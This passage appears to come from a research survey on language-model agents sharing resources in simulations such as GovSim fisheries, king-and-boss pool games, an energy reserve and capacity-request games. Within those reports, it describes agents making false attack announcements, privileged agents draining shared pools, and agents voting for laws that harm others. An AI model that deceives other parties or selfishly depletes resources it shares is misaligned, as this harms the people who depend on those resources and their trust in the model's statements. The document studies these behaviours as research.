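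With a plentiful lake, nobody starved in 30 of 40 runs with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The p-value was 0.035 before correction and 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons, so the gain could be due to chance. The effect also varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no successful runs without laws and four out of five with them, while Mistral Small 4 had three without laws and one with them.

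Laws made little difference when food was short. In one version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can replace only 32.5 units a month, slightly less than the five agents need. Groups avoided starvation in 2 of 40 runs, with or without laws. In the harshest version, the lake can replace only 28 units, enough for exactly four agents, and laws raised the number of successful runs from zero to one.

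Agents often proposed removing members, but the others nearly always voted these proposals down. Across the three versions, 35 percent of proposed catch limits passed, compared with only 1.6 percent of proposals whose preview named agents that would be removed. Voters sometimes had good reason to refuse. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have removed at least two agents, although a full lake could have fed four.

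Rehm then took a law from one of the runs and put variants of it to a vote. Only 8 percent voted in favour when the preview named the agent to be removed, but 55 percent did when the same removal would happen only in a later crisis. Timing mattered more than naming the agent, since immediate removal of one unnamed agent got only 15 percent. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so ignorance of it does not explain the difference.

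Two changes helped under the harshest conditions. When agents reasoned at length before proposing and deciding, the number of successful runs rose from 1 to 11 out of 40, and the group removed members in all 11. Starting the treasury with 100 units also produced 11 successes, but in ten of those all five agents stayed because they voted to share out the money. Letting one agent pass laws alone produced six successes, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

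### One agent with more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives agents unequal power from the start. In its simulation, SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds without talking. As in GovSim, what they leave doubles, up to the original amount, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

In the equal game, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the boss game, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last but may take everything that remains. In the fourth game, the king first announces how much is in the pool and can lie about it. Borah ran each game five times per model. For the six models in the main results, these percentages of runs lasted all twelve rounds:

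| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A king can take a share without ruining the pool. If the three others take $15 each, $75 remains, and the pool recovers fully as long as the king takes no more than $15, or 20 percent of that. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini took an average of 96 percent of what remained.

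The boss game is in some ways more striking, because the boss is not allowed to take more than anyone else. Letting the boss move last and see the others' choices was enough to take GPT-4o-mini from always sustaining the pool to never sustaining it.

The good results in the equal game are less informative than they seem, because Borah's agents also receive a quarter of whatever is left in the pool each round. Taking an extra $3 earns an agent $1 but costs it 75 cents of its share, so its immediate gain is only 25 cents. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn an agent nothing until a later month. This difference may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini sustained Borah's pool without talking but emptied the GovSim lake at once. SovSim has no conversations, so it cannot test whether the other agents could have persuaded a king to show restraint.

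### How agents stand to one another

A weaker intervention changes only how the prompt describes the group, without changing any agent's powers. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three or five agents play the GovSim fishery. Their prompts describe positive or negative ties between pairs of agents. A tie concerns attitude (how favourably they see each other), trust (how much they believe each other) or influence (how they respond to each other's proposals).

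In groups of three, the prompt describes a tie between every pair. In groups of five, the ties can also form a chain, a star around one agent, or a tree. These networks determine only which pairs the prompt mentions, and all the agents can still talk to one another.

Shen and colleagues combined survival, catch, equality and overuse into one score. In 10 of 12 comparisons, covering four models and three types of tie, groups of three agents scored clearly higher when all their ties were positive than when all were negative. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B.

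Describing ties as positive did not reliably produce better results than leaving ties unmentioned. In groups of five, it made little difference for GPT-4.1, often helped Llama-3.3-70B, and sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the other two models. Even stating that all ties were neutral changed the results. In debates on factual questions, all-positive ties usually lowered accuracy, and in some cases the agents agreed more often but on worse answers. Friendly wording may therefore mainly make agents quicker to agree, which protects a lake only if they agree on a safe catch.

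### False statements between agents

GovSim reveals every agent's harvest, so a broken promise is obvious within a month. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies statements that are harder to rely on. Twenty gpt-5-mini agents each control polluting industry, green industry and military forces. They can attack their neighbours in a network to steal industry, and everyone loses if pollution uses up the shared biosphere. Their prompt includes the false claim that green industry can restore the biosphere.

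In most runs, agents announced each turn whether they would attack next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44 percent of announcements were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65 percent when it allowed lying. In most false announcements, an agent threatened an attack and then either did not attack or attacked someone other than the named target. In at most 2 percent of announcements, an agent promised peace and then attacked.

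The 44 percent figure is probably too high an estimate of deliberate lying. The situation can change between the announcement and the next turn, so an agent may have meant what it said and then changed its mind.

Even unreliable announcements seemed to help the group. The main runs all started with a large biosphere, which ran out in 40 percent of runs without announcements and 7 percent of runs with them, although fewer individual agents survived in the runs with announcements. Showing agents how truthful their neighbours had been hardly changed how often they lied, but the biosphere never ran out in the main runs with this record. It always ran out, despite the record, in a later test that started with a much smaller biosphere. Telling agents how much of the biosphere was left made them less careful when it was large, and they preserved 57 percent of it instead of 73 percent. This contradicts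 the paper's abstract. Agents in this game lie only about attacks, so how often they would lie about their use of a resource is unknown.

### Forecasting, aims or wording

Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures in GovSim to poor forecasting, since most models could not work out how their harvests would affect the stock. To test this, they gave each model four sets of 150 short problems about the game. The best predictor of survival time was how often a model chose a sustainable harvest when deciding alone, which accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models. No model chose sustainably more than 30 percent of the time. The effect of supplying the safe amount also fits this explanation. But models that do well on such problems are probably also better at negotiating and much else, so the correlation alone doesn't show that forecasting is the cause.

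Poor forecasting can't explain why most of the pools collapsed in Borah's games with a king. GPT-4o-mini solved all 50 problems about sustainable harvests, and all six models scored at least 92 percent when choosing between a short-term gain and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. The equal game is less of a challenge to Piatti and colleagues, because the models that could pick a sustainable harvest did sustain the pool in that game.

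Selfishness explains the kings better. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round and then took a large share. A patient, selfish player would do the same, since nothing is left to protect after the last round. Rehm also found self-interest in voting. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own removal laws 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3 percent of the time when it named the voter.

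It fits the GovSim collapses less well. An agent that wanted as many fish as possible would have little reason to stop at exactly one-fifth of the lake, as GPT-4o-mini's agents did. One of these agents, placed in a group with DeepSeek-V3 agents, said it had taken 20 tons to get ahead. But it said this after the others had challenged it, and a model's explanation of its choice may not describe what caused the choice.

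The best evidence that wording matters comes from a fourth story that Curvo and colleagues wrote for GovSim, in which housemates have to clear away trash that builds up and would eventually make the house unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe the arithmetic as equivalent to the fishery's, yet eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that models, like people, may try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A simpler possibility is that agents work hard at whatever job they are assigned, which keeps the house clean but depletes the fish.

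In Rehm's votes, agents facing fatal scarcity accepted a law removing themselves 34 percent of the time. A one-sentence note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Explaining the shortage of fish had little effect on whether agents voted to remove others, which is further evidence that forecasting is not the main obstacle.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach a different conclusion. In its simulation of irrigation and fishing in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia, prompts that asked agents to be altruistic or rational changed behaviour less than changes in payoffs did. But the payoff-based approach used an algorithm to calculate the equilibrium, so the comparison doesn't show that language models themselves respond more to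 payoffs than to words.

Poor forecasting probably explains many of the collapses in games with early models, since telling the models how much they could safely take was often enough to prevent collapse. It explains little when one agent can take whatever the others leave. The effects of a model's aims are harder to separate from those of the prompt's wording, because a language model does not need fish, and whatever it pursues in the game comes from its training and its prompt. A result such as "the agents were selfish" therefore always describes a particular model under particular instructions.

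### Groups of copies

Nearly all these experiments used three to five copies of one model, which makes cooperation easier than in an open population. An agent that settles on 10 tons has some reason to expect its copies to do the same, and five agents can all hear from one another before the next harvest. Small groups also need less patience than large ones to sustain an agreement through threats, as in the overuse game.

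Mixed groups show how little a score among copies may reveal. Curvo and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini with models that had sustained the fishery on their own:

| Group | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | a third | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 |

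In groups of four capable agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month and cut back after the others talked to it. This was enough to sustain the fishery when the other four were DeepSeek-V3 agents but not when they were GPT-4-turbo agents, even though groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents had perfect scores.

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually well-behaved agents can still cause collective harm when they share finite resources, so researchers should study the rules of the group as well as the models. The paper is a position statement without new data, but the results from the mixed groups and from Borah's kings support it. In both, models that had managed a resource well among equals failed after a change in who they were playing with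 or what one of them was allowed to do.

The assistants that share an online service are in a harder position than any of the GovSim groups because they cannot negotiate or see what each of the others has used. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of hundreds of agents, which are closer to this situation.

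## Experiments: language-model agents sharing a renewable stock without communication

In GovSim, agents find out every month who took what, and they can object to it. The agents in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment also share a resource, a reserve of stored electricity, but they see only how much is left and cannot contact one another.

### The energy reserve

Each of four agents manages electricity for one customer. By day the customer has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare, which the agent can store in the customer's own battery or contribute to the shared reserve. At night the customer needs 10 kWh. An agent that has stored the whole surplus in the battery is still 2.75 kWh short, so four such agents together want 11 kWh a night from the reserve. An agent can also switch off up to 3 kWh of less essential demand. If requests exceed what the reserve holds, every agent gets the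 same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. A renewable source refills it according to the growth rule of the Gordon–Schaefer model, so it refills fastest when half full, gaining 15r kWh per round, where r is the growth rate, and not at all when empty. Heavy use also gradually reduces the reserve's capacity.

In the main experiment only r changes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe each condition by its demand-to-yield ratio,

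ρ = demand on the reserve / fastest possible regrowth = 11/(15r).

Below 1, the reserve can supply everything the agents need indefinitely. Above 1, it cannot, and somebody has to go without some electricity.

The shortfall is small, though. At ρ = 1.2, the fastest regrowth is 9.17 kWh, 1.83 kWh less than the agents' total demand. Ignoring wear, the agents could keep the reserve half full forever if each switched off 0.46 of its 3 flexible kWh every night.

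Each agent is instructed to keep its own customer supplied "for as long as the run lasts". The prompt includes a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers its future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but no request to protect the reserve. Agents are shown the current level and the expected inflow, but not what the others took earlier or that the run will last 24 rounds.

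### Where the reserve ran down

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure overuse by the reserve gap. Each round's gap is the amount by which the reserve falls short of half its capacity, divided by half its capacity, and the gaps are averaged over all rounds. If half capacity is 30 kWh, a night that ends with 15 kWh in the reserve counts as 0.5, an empty reserve counts as 1, and a reserve of 30 kWh or more counts as 0.

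All four agents in a run used the same model, and each model played ten runs per condition. The average gaps were:

| | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fastest regrowth (kWh)** | 13.75 | 11 | 10 | 9.17 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| **Gemini-3.1-flash-lite** | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| **Grok-4.3** | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

For each model, every run at ρ = 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at ρ = 1.0, so a few bad runs do not explain the change at the threshold. At ρ = 1.2, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, and it did not recover.

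At ρ = 1.2, the groups bought an average of 17 to 40 kWh from the grid over the whole run, depending on the model, with at least 93 percent of it bought in the second half. The same agents that had drained the reserve paid for this electricity.

### Would selfish users have saved it?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this overuse "self-defeating". They base this on two calculations that use the same reserve and possible actions. Both count each kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and each kWh switched off as a loss of one half, and discount later rounds by a factor γ.

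In the social-planner calculation, one planner picks a policy for all four customers to minimize their total loss. In the open-access calculation, each customer minimizes only its own loss, given what the others do. With γ = 0.95, the reserve gap is zero in both calculations at every value of ρ in the table. Selfish customers who cared that much about later rounds would therefore have saved the reserve.

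With γ = 0.90, the planner still sustains the reserve in these conditions, but selfish users produce gaps of 0.356 at ρ = 1.1 and 0.582 at ρ = 1.2. At ρ = 1.2, the gap drops sharply from 0.326 with γ = 0.92 to 0.038 with γ = 0.93. Service 14 rounds ahead counts about half as much as tonight's at γ = 0.95, and less than a quarter as much at γ = 0.90.

The planner's result is more robust than the open-access result because it shows a way to sustain the reserve, which means the agents could have avoided depletion. The open-access result depends more on what the imaginary users are allowed to do. Each user picks fixed fractions for the whole game, such as how much of its unmet need to request, and cannot change them as the reserve rises or falls. This is similar to the version of the fish war in which countries commit to all their catches in advance, where commitment was enough to remove overuse.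 Selfish users who could react to the reserve might deplete it even at γ = 0.95. The search for an equilibrium also stops once no user can find a change that raises its payoff by more than about 5 percent, so some users may still be able to gain slightly by changing their choices.

### Impatience or a simpler rule

GPT's gaps fall between those of selfish users with γ of 0.91 and 0.92. Gemini's fall between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's are close to those for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like "impatient optimisers". They say this describes the path of the reserve and is not an estimate of a discount factor inside the models, and that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same path.

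The published equations make it possible to test the comparison against something much simpler. Suppose every agent stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off and asks the reserve for whatever it still needs. This rule involves no forecast and no discount factor. It leaves no gap at ρ = 0.8 or 1.0, just like the Grok agents. The table below adds the other scarce conditions, including a further experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised both the growth rate and demand while keeping ρ at 1.2:

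| Reserve gap | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 | ρ = 1.2, faster regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok-4.3 agents** | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| **Selfish optimisers, γ = 0.90** | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| **Agents that ask for all they need** | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The simple rule matches the Grok agents' behaviour in all three conditions, while the impatient optimisers match it in only two. In those two, an optimiser with γ = 0.90 apparently does best by asking for everything it needs, so both explanations imply the same gap. In the third condition, where the stock regrows faster, the optimiser would hold back, but the Grok agents did not.

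Even this rule doesn't describe everything Grok did. At ρ = 1.2, four agents that never switched anything off would have bought about 110 kWh from the grid after the reserve ran out. The Grok agents bought 28, so they must have cut their demand once the shortage began. A much smaller cut made earlier would have prevented the shortage.

Agents using the other two models did show some restraint. The simple rule empties the reserve by round 14, but it lasted on average until about round 17 with Gemini agents and round 20 with GPT agents.

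At ρ = 1.2, asking the models to reason for longer reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not significantly change the gaps of GPT and Grok. Poor planning is a likelier explanation for Gemini's original gap than giving little weight to later rounds, because more reasoning would not obviously have helped with the latter.

Researchers can also measure patience more directly. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and another sum later, and estimates the interest rate that best fits their answers. It separately tests whether a model can apply an interest rate stated in the prompt, since a model that cannot do the arithmetic may look impatient when it isn't. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also uses choices between two rewards at different times to separate preference from planning, and notes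 the need to check whether a fitted discount function is stable across contexts.

Language models may not have a stable discount factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices between a reward now and a reward later did not fit standard discounting. Some models did not even become reliably more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew.

A discount factor of 0.90 wouldn't necessarily be a mistake either. The agents didn't know when the run would end, and an agent that estimated a 10 percent chance of each round being the last would be right to discount at that rate.

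### Strategies written as code

The energy agents make a new decision every night. Willis and colleagues instead had models write programs that play without consulting the model again. Developers can inspect such a program before anyone uses it, and running hundreds of copies costs almost nothing. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had used the same method for two-player games.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games, one of which was a commons. Half of the prompts asked for a "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial" strategy. The other half asked for a "selfish" strategy or used a similar word. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each kind of instruction in each game. According to the prompts, users are anonymous, cannot communicate, and learn after each round how many others held back but not which ones.

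In the commons game, n users share a stock S. A user that holds back takes S/(2n), and a heavy user takes twice as much, S/n. If L is what they leave and Z is the largest possible stock, the next round starts with

L + 2L(1 − L/Z).

Suppose four users share a full stock of 16. If they all hold back and take 2 each, 8 remain and the stock grows back to 16. If they all take heavily, at 4 each, the stock is gone after one round.

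If only one agent takes heavily, it gets 4 units and the other three get 2 each. They leave 6, which grows by 2 · 6 · (1 − 6/16) = 7.5, so the next round starts with 13.5. The heavy user has gained 2 units. If everyone holds back from then on, the smaller stock will leave each agent, including the heavy user, with about 0.7 units less over the later rounds.

### One heavy user among 64

The proportional damage to the stock shrinks as the group grows. If everyone else holds back, one heavy round by one user lowers a full stock by a share of

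1/(2n) + 1/(2n²),

which is 16 percent with four users and 0.8 percent with 64. If the full stock is again 4 units per user, the heavy user still gains 2 units, but its own later loss drops from 0.7 units to about 0.03. The total loss to the others stays at roughly 2 units. It is just spread over 63 users instead of three, as with the uncounted costs in the overuse game.

The difference is even clearer if one user takes heavily in every round and the others never react. With four users, the stock eventually settles at 44 percent of its maximum. The heavy user then gets 1.8 units a round, less than the 2 it would get if it held back too. The heavy user could still come out ahead in a short game, because the stock takes many rounds to fall that far. With 64 users, the stock settles at 98 percent and the heavy user gets 3.9 units a round, almost double what it would get by holding back.

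A large group can sustain the stock when one user always takes heavily, but the stock shrinks towards zero if at least a third of users do.

Retaliation is also harder in a large group. With four users, a program can resume heavy use as soon as one of its three opponents does. With 64, a program that reacted to a single heavy user would hardly ever hold back. One that waited until half the group were heavy users would react only after the stock was at risk.

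### Instructions and models

To compare the strategies, Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible record of what three opponents might do over seven rounds. In the commons game, the programs held back in the following percentages of cases:

| | Collective | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 51 | 28 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 33 | 12 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 67 | 15 |

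The instructions shifted behavior in the intended direction for every model, but the choice of model also mattered. Gemini's collective programs held back only slightly more often than Claude's selfish ones.

The exact word in the prompt also mattered. For all three models in the commons game, strategies written under the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". A user who chose "collective" to get an assistant that protects the shared resource might not get one.

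These percentages are a poor guide to actual play. Gemini's selfish programs have the lowest figure in the table, yet groups of four Gemini programs did well with any mix of instructions. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely than other models' to hold back in the first round, and Willis and colleagues think this explains much of Gemini's success. An average over all possible records gives little weight to the first round, because most of those records describe games that went badly, and programs that start well may never encounter them.

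Gemini's advantage disappeared in large groups. With 64 users, even a group made up entirely of its collective programs reached only 50 percent of the attainable range of welfare (total payoff). Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well among themselves at every group size.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sustained a stock in groups of four here but drained the energy reserve in groups of the same size. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. The programs receive the number of others who held back, follow a plan made in advance, and can keep the stock full by choosing the lower of two fixed options. The energy agents have to work out for themselves how much to give up.

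### Copying what pays

Willis and colleagues then asked which models and instructions users would choose if they copied successful peers. In each generation, every simulated user plays four games in random groups. It then looks at one other user at random and copies that user's model or instruction, or both where they differ, with probability

1/(1 + e^(−k · (the other's payoff − its own payoff))).

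The payoffs are rescaled, and k determines how strongly users respond to a difference in payoff. In the main experiment, where k is 1, the chance of copying the other user is 50 percent if both earned the same, 73 percent if the other earned 1 more, and 27 percent if the other earned 1 less. Users also occasionally switch model or instruction at random, so no option disappears permanently. After any change, the user draws a new program from the matching set. Willis and colleagues ran this process for 2,000 generations, 100 times per group size, and averaged the last 100 generations.

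In the commons game, groups of four ended at 91 percent of the attainable range of welfare, and 56 percent of users chose collective instructions. Groups of 64 ended at 15 percent of that range, and 19 percent of users chose collective instructions.

Small groups help the collective instruction persist, partly by chance. Within a mixed group, selfish users usually earn more than collective users. But if half the population is collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists only of collective users, and such groups can do so well that others copy their members. A random group of 64 will practically never be all collective.

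Gemini also accounts for much of the good result in small groups, where 84 percent of users ended up with it. When Willis and colleagues raised k to 4, the share of collective users in groups of four fell to 12 percent, yet welfare rose to 94 percent because 87 percent of users had adopted Gemini with selfish instructions. In groups of 64, welfare fell to 8 percent. With k at 0.25, welfare was 83 percent in small groups and 24 percent in large ones. The figures depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs, but large groups did far worse in every case.

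Real users may not behave like this. The simulated users can see what others earn, switch freely, and have no brand loyalty. Someone whose assistant shares an online service with thousands of others rarely knows how those assistants are set up, let alone how well they do.

The game is also narrow, because users have only two options and cannot respond to a shrinking stock by taking a little less, as the energy agents could. The programs stay fixed during play. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by contrast, a language model gets its program's results, revises the program and tries again. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), all agents run one such program, but it can use each agent's number to assign different jobs or have agents take turns. This requires a designer who controls the whole group, and users of competing assistants have no such designer.

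### Asking what everyone should do

Piatti and colleagues had improved the results in GovSim by asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. Economists formalize this idea as a Kantian equilibrium. In a game where all agents are in the same position, it is the action that each agent would want all of them to take. In the introductory Prisoner's Dilemma, that action is holding back, because each assistant finishes 6 jobs if both hold back and 3 if neither does.

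In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper, Samoylenko tried this as an instruction to language-model agents that share limited computing resources. Some agents aim for the highest payoff, while others are prompted to reason in the Kantian way. Samoylenko finds that language models can reproduce such reasoning, with several qualifications, and that it may be useful in practice. But the results depend on how the prompt describes the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes seemed to do better than stronger ones. As with the word "collective", a well-meant instruction may not have the intended effect.

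Another option is to train the disposition into the model. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* fine-tunes models on small sets of artificial examples, either to maximize only their own payoff or to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted alike. Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated too readily and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximizing its payoff.

Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, built the same principle into a reinforcement learner instead of a language model. For each action, an agent estimates what it would earn if everyone took that action. It updates the estimate only after rounds in which all agents chose the same action, and a single yes-or-no signal indicates whether they did. Independent learners usually have difficulty because their rewards depend on what the others have learned so far, but the reward for an action that everyone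 takes does not. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all agents' estimates converge to the same values and that acting on these values is a Kantian equilibrium.

Agents that explore separately rarely all choose the same catch. Five agents choosing at random among ten catch sizes would do so once in 10,000 rounds on average, and 200 agents practically never would. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore let large groups share their random choices, so that all agents try the same catch at once. With this help, up to 200 agents learned to sustain the GovSim fishery and caught equal amounts.

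Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection. A lone defector in a large group is hard to deter because it reduces its own future catch so little. In the 64-user game of Willis and colleagues, a user that defected while the other 63, all Kantian, held back would earn about twice as much as each of them, and they would start to copy it.

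## Experiments: language-model agents requesting a fixed capacity

When four agents share a service with room for two, two have to wait while the others use it. Mori and Johnson tested whether language-model agents could settle who waits without talking to one another.

Three or four agents (N) compete for one or two units of capacity (C) over 30 to 100 rounds. An agent scores 1 point if it requests capacity and there is room for everyone who asked, or if it waits and the others overload the resource. Otherwise it loses a point. The prompt gives N and C, lists how many agents asked in recent rounds, and tells the agent to win as often as possible.

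Under this rule, an agent that waits loses a point even when the others have taken exactly the available capacity and another request would have caused an overload. With three agents and one unit, the scores add up to −1 point whether one agent gets the unit and two wait, or two ask and neither gets it. The group's total score is therefore no better in the orderly round than in the overloaded one.

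### The random benchmark

Mori and Johnson compare the language models with agents that ignore the history and ask at random with probability

p = C/N.

Expected demand then equals capacity. For three agents and one unit, p is 1/3 and the overload rate is the 25.9 percent calculated earlier. For four agents and two units, p is 1/2, so all 16 possible outcomes are equally likely. Four of them have three requests and one has four requests, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25 percent.

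Language models caused far more overloads in the four-agent game. Groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8 percent of rounds, compared with 72.5 percent for groups of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

With three agents and one unit, the result depended heavily on the personality in the prompt. All three agents had the same personality in these runs, which used only the larger models:

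| Personality | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can make a shared system less safe, and that agents should randomize when overloads are dangerous.

### What an agent playing to win should do

The benchmark suits an operator who wants demand to match capacity, but the agents' instructions were to win. Mori and Johnson acknowledge in an appendix that these goals differ. They show that three agents competing for one unit score the most as a group if each requests it half the time, which causes an overload in 50 percent of rounds. They do not calculate the equilibrium, but it follows from their payoff rule.

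Suppose two of the three agents follow the benchmark and each ask with probability 1/3. If the third asks, it wins when neither of the others asks, which happens 44 percent of the time. If it waits, it wins only when both others ask, which happens 11 percent of the time. It should therefore ask in every round, so the benchmark is not an equilibrium.

When all agents randomize in the same way at equilibrium, asking and waiting must win equally often. If K is the number of other agents that ask, this means

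P(K ≤ C − 1) = P(K ≥ C + 1).

For three agents and one unit, the condition is (1 − p)² = p², so p is 1/2. For four agents and two units, it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives a p of about 0.653. The chance that at least three of the four ask is then p³(4 − 3p), or about 57 percent.

| | 3 agents, 1 unit | 4 agents, 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| **Overload under the random benchmark** | 26% | 31% |
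| **Overload at the mixed equilibrium** | 50% | 57% |
| **Overload with language models** | 25–89%, by personality | 54% (smaller), 73% (larger) |

The smaller models overload the resource about as often as four independent agents would if each made a request in 64 percent of rounds, which is close to the equilibrium figure of 65 percent. The benchmark is still useful for the four-agent game because it is the best shared request probability for the group, with an average of 1.25 winners per round compared with 1.11 at equilibrium. The overload rate is 31 percent at the benchmark and 57 percent at equilibrium. This gap arises because every agent tries to maximize its own wins, so better reasoning by each agent would not close it.

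The larger models did ask too often. Four independent agents would match these models' overload rate if each asked in 74 percent of rounds. An agent in such a group would win 41 percent of the time by waiting and only 17 percent by asking. Waiting would have won even more often for the optimists. If three agents each ask in 79 percent of rounds, they cause an overload in 89 percent of rounds, and one of them could win 63 percent of the time by always waiting.

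The risk-averse agents were at the opposite extreme. They compare most favorably with the random benchmark, but agents that acted independently and had the same overload rate would leave the unit unused in almost a third of rounds, and any one of them would do better by requesting it every time.

These calculations assume that agents choose independently. The game also has equilibria in which agents keep to fixed roles, and some of these are bad for the operator. If the same three of four agents ask for two units in every round, the resource is always overloaded. None of the three can gain by stopping, because the other two requests would then fit and the agent that stopped would still lose a point. A high overload rate alone therefore doesn't prove that agents are playing badly.

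### Asking too often or asking together

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models reading the same history reach similar conclusions, so their choices are correlated, meaning they coincide more often than independent choices would. Their measurements from the three-agent runs offer little support for this. On a scale where 1 means the agents' choices always move together and 3 means they are uncorrelated, the four personality groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and a control group that tossed coins scored 2.80. The optimists seem to have overloaded the resource because each asked too often, and they would have done so even without any correlation.

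The comparison between smaller and larger models is also weak. Mori and Johnson warn that their 43 runs vary the number of agents, capacity, model size, personality and method of randomizing all at once. In some runs, for instance, software reversed 15 percent of the agents' decisions at random. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the two overload rates.

Mori and Johnson also sort the 154 agents from all runs into three clusters by behaviour. Almost half asked for a unit in 85 percent of rounds on average and rarely got one. A quarter asked in only 20 percent, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. The remaining 27 percent asked in 59 percent of rounds and succeeded most often. The paper calls these clusters tribes, but they only group agents that behaved alike, since the agents couldn't identify or contact one another.

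The paper's clustering results cast doubt on the 72.5 percent overload rate for larger models, if both describe the same runs. The paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in the most successful cluster. On average, members of that cluster contributed to an overload in 20.6 percent of rounds. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so at a 72.5 percent overload rate the 20 agents would have contributed to one in at least 54 percent of rounds on average. The cluster's average would then be above 20.6 percent even if its other 23 members never contributed to an overload.

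### Johnson's crossover

Johnson used the same payoff rule to test whether the answer depends on scarcity. Seven agents competed for between one and six units. They ran on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which are very small by current standards.

Each model reads a string of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. Software adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the digits from 0 to C. The sum, m, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition d, the number between 0 and 1 that determines whether it follows its model's forecast. It asks with probability

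d · m + (1 − d)(1 − m).

If the model predicts a 70 percent chance that there is room, an agent with a disposition of 1 asks 70 percent of the time and one with a disposition of 0 asks 30 percent of the time. An agent with a disposition of 0.5 asks half the time regardless of the prediction.

Johnson compares five populations, from the simplest to the most elaborate:

| Level | How agents decide | Disposition | Agents form groups |
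|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random, with probability C/N | Not used | No |
| 2 | Identical models | Adapts | No |
| 3 | Different models | Fixed at 1 | No |
| 4 | Different models | Adapts | No |
| 5 | Different models | Adapts | Yes |

At capacity ratios below about 0.5, Level 1 had the fewest overloads and Level 2 the most. Above about 0.6, Levels 4 and 5 hardly ever overloaded the resource and did better than Level 1. The curves for all five levels cross near 0.5. Johnson found a crossover near the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

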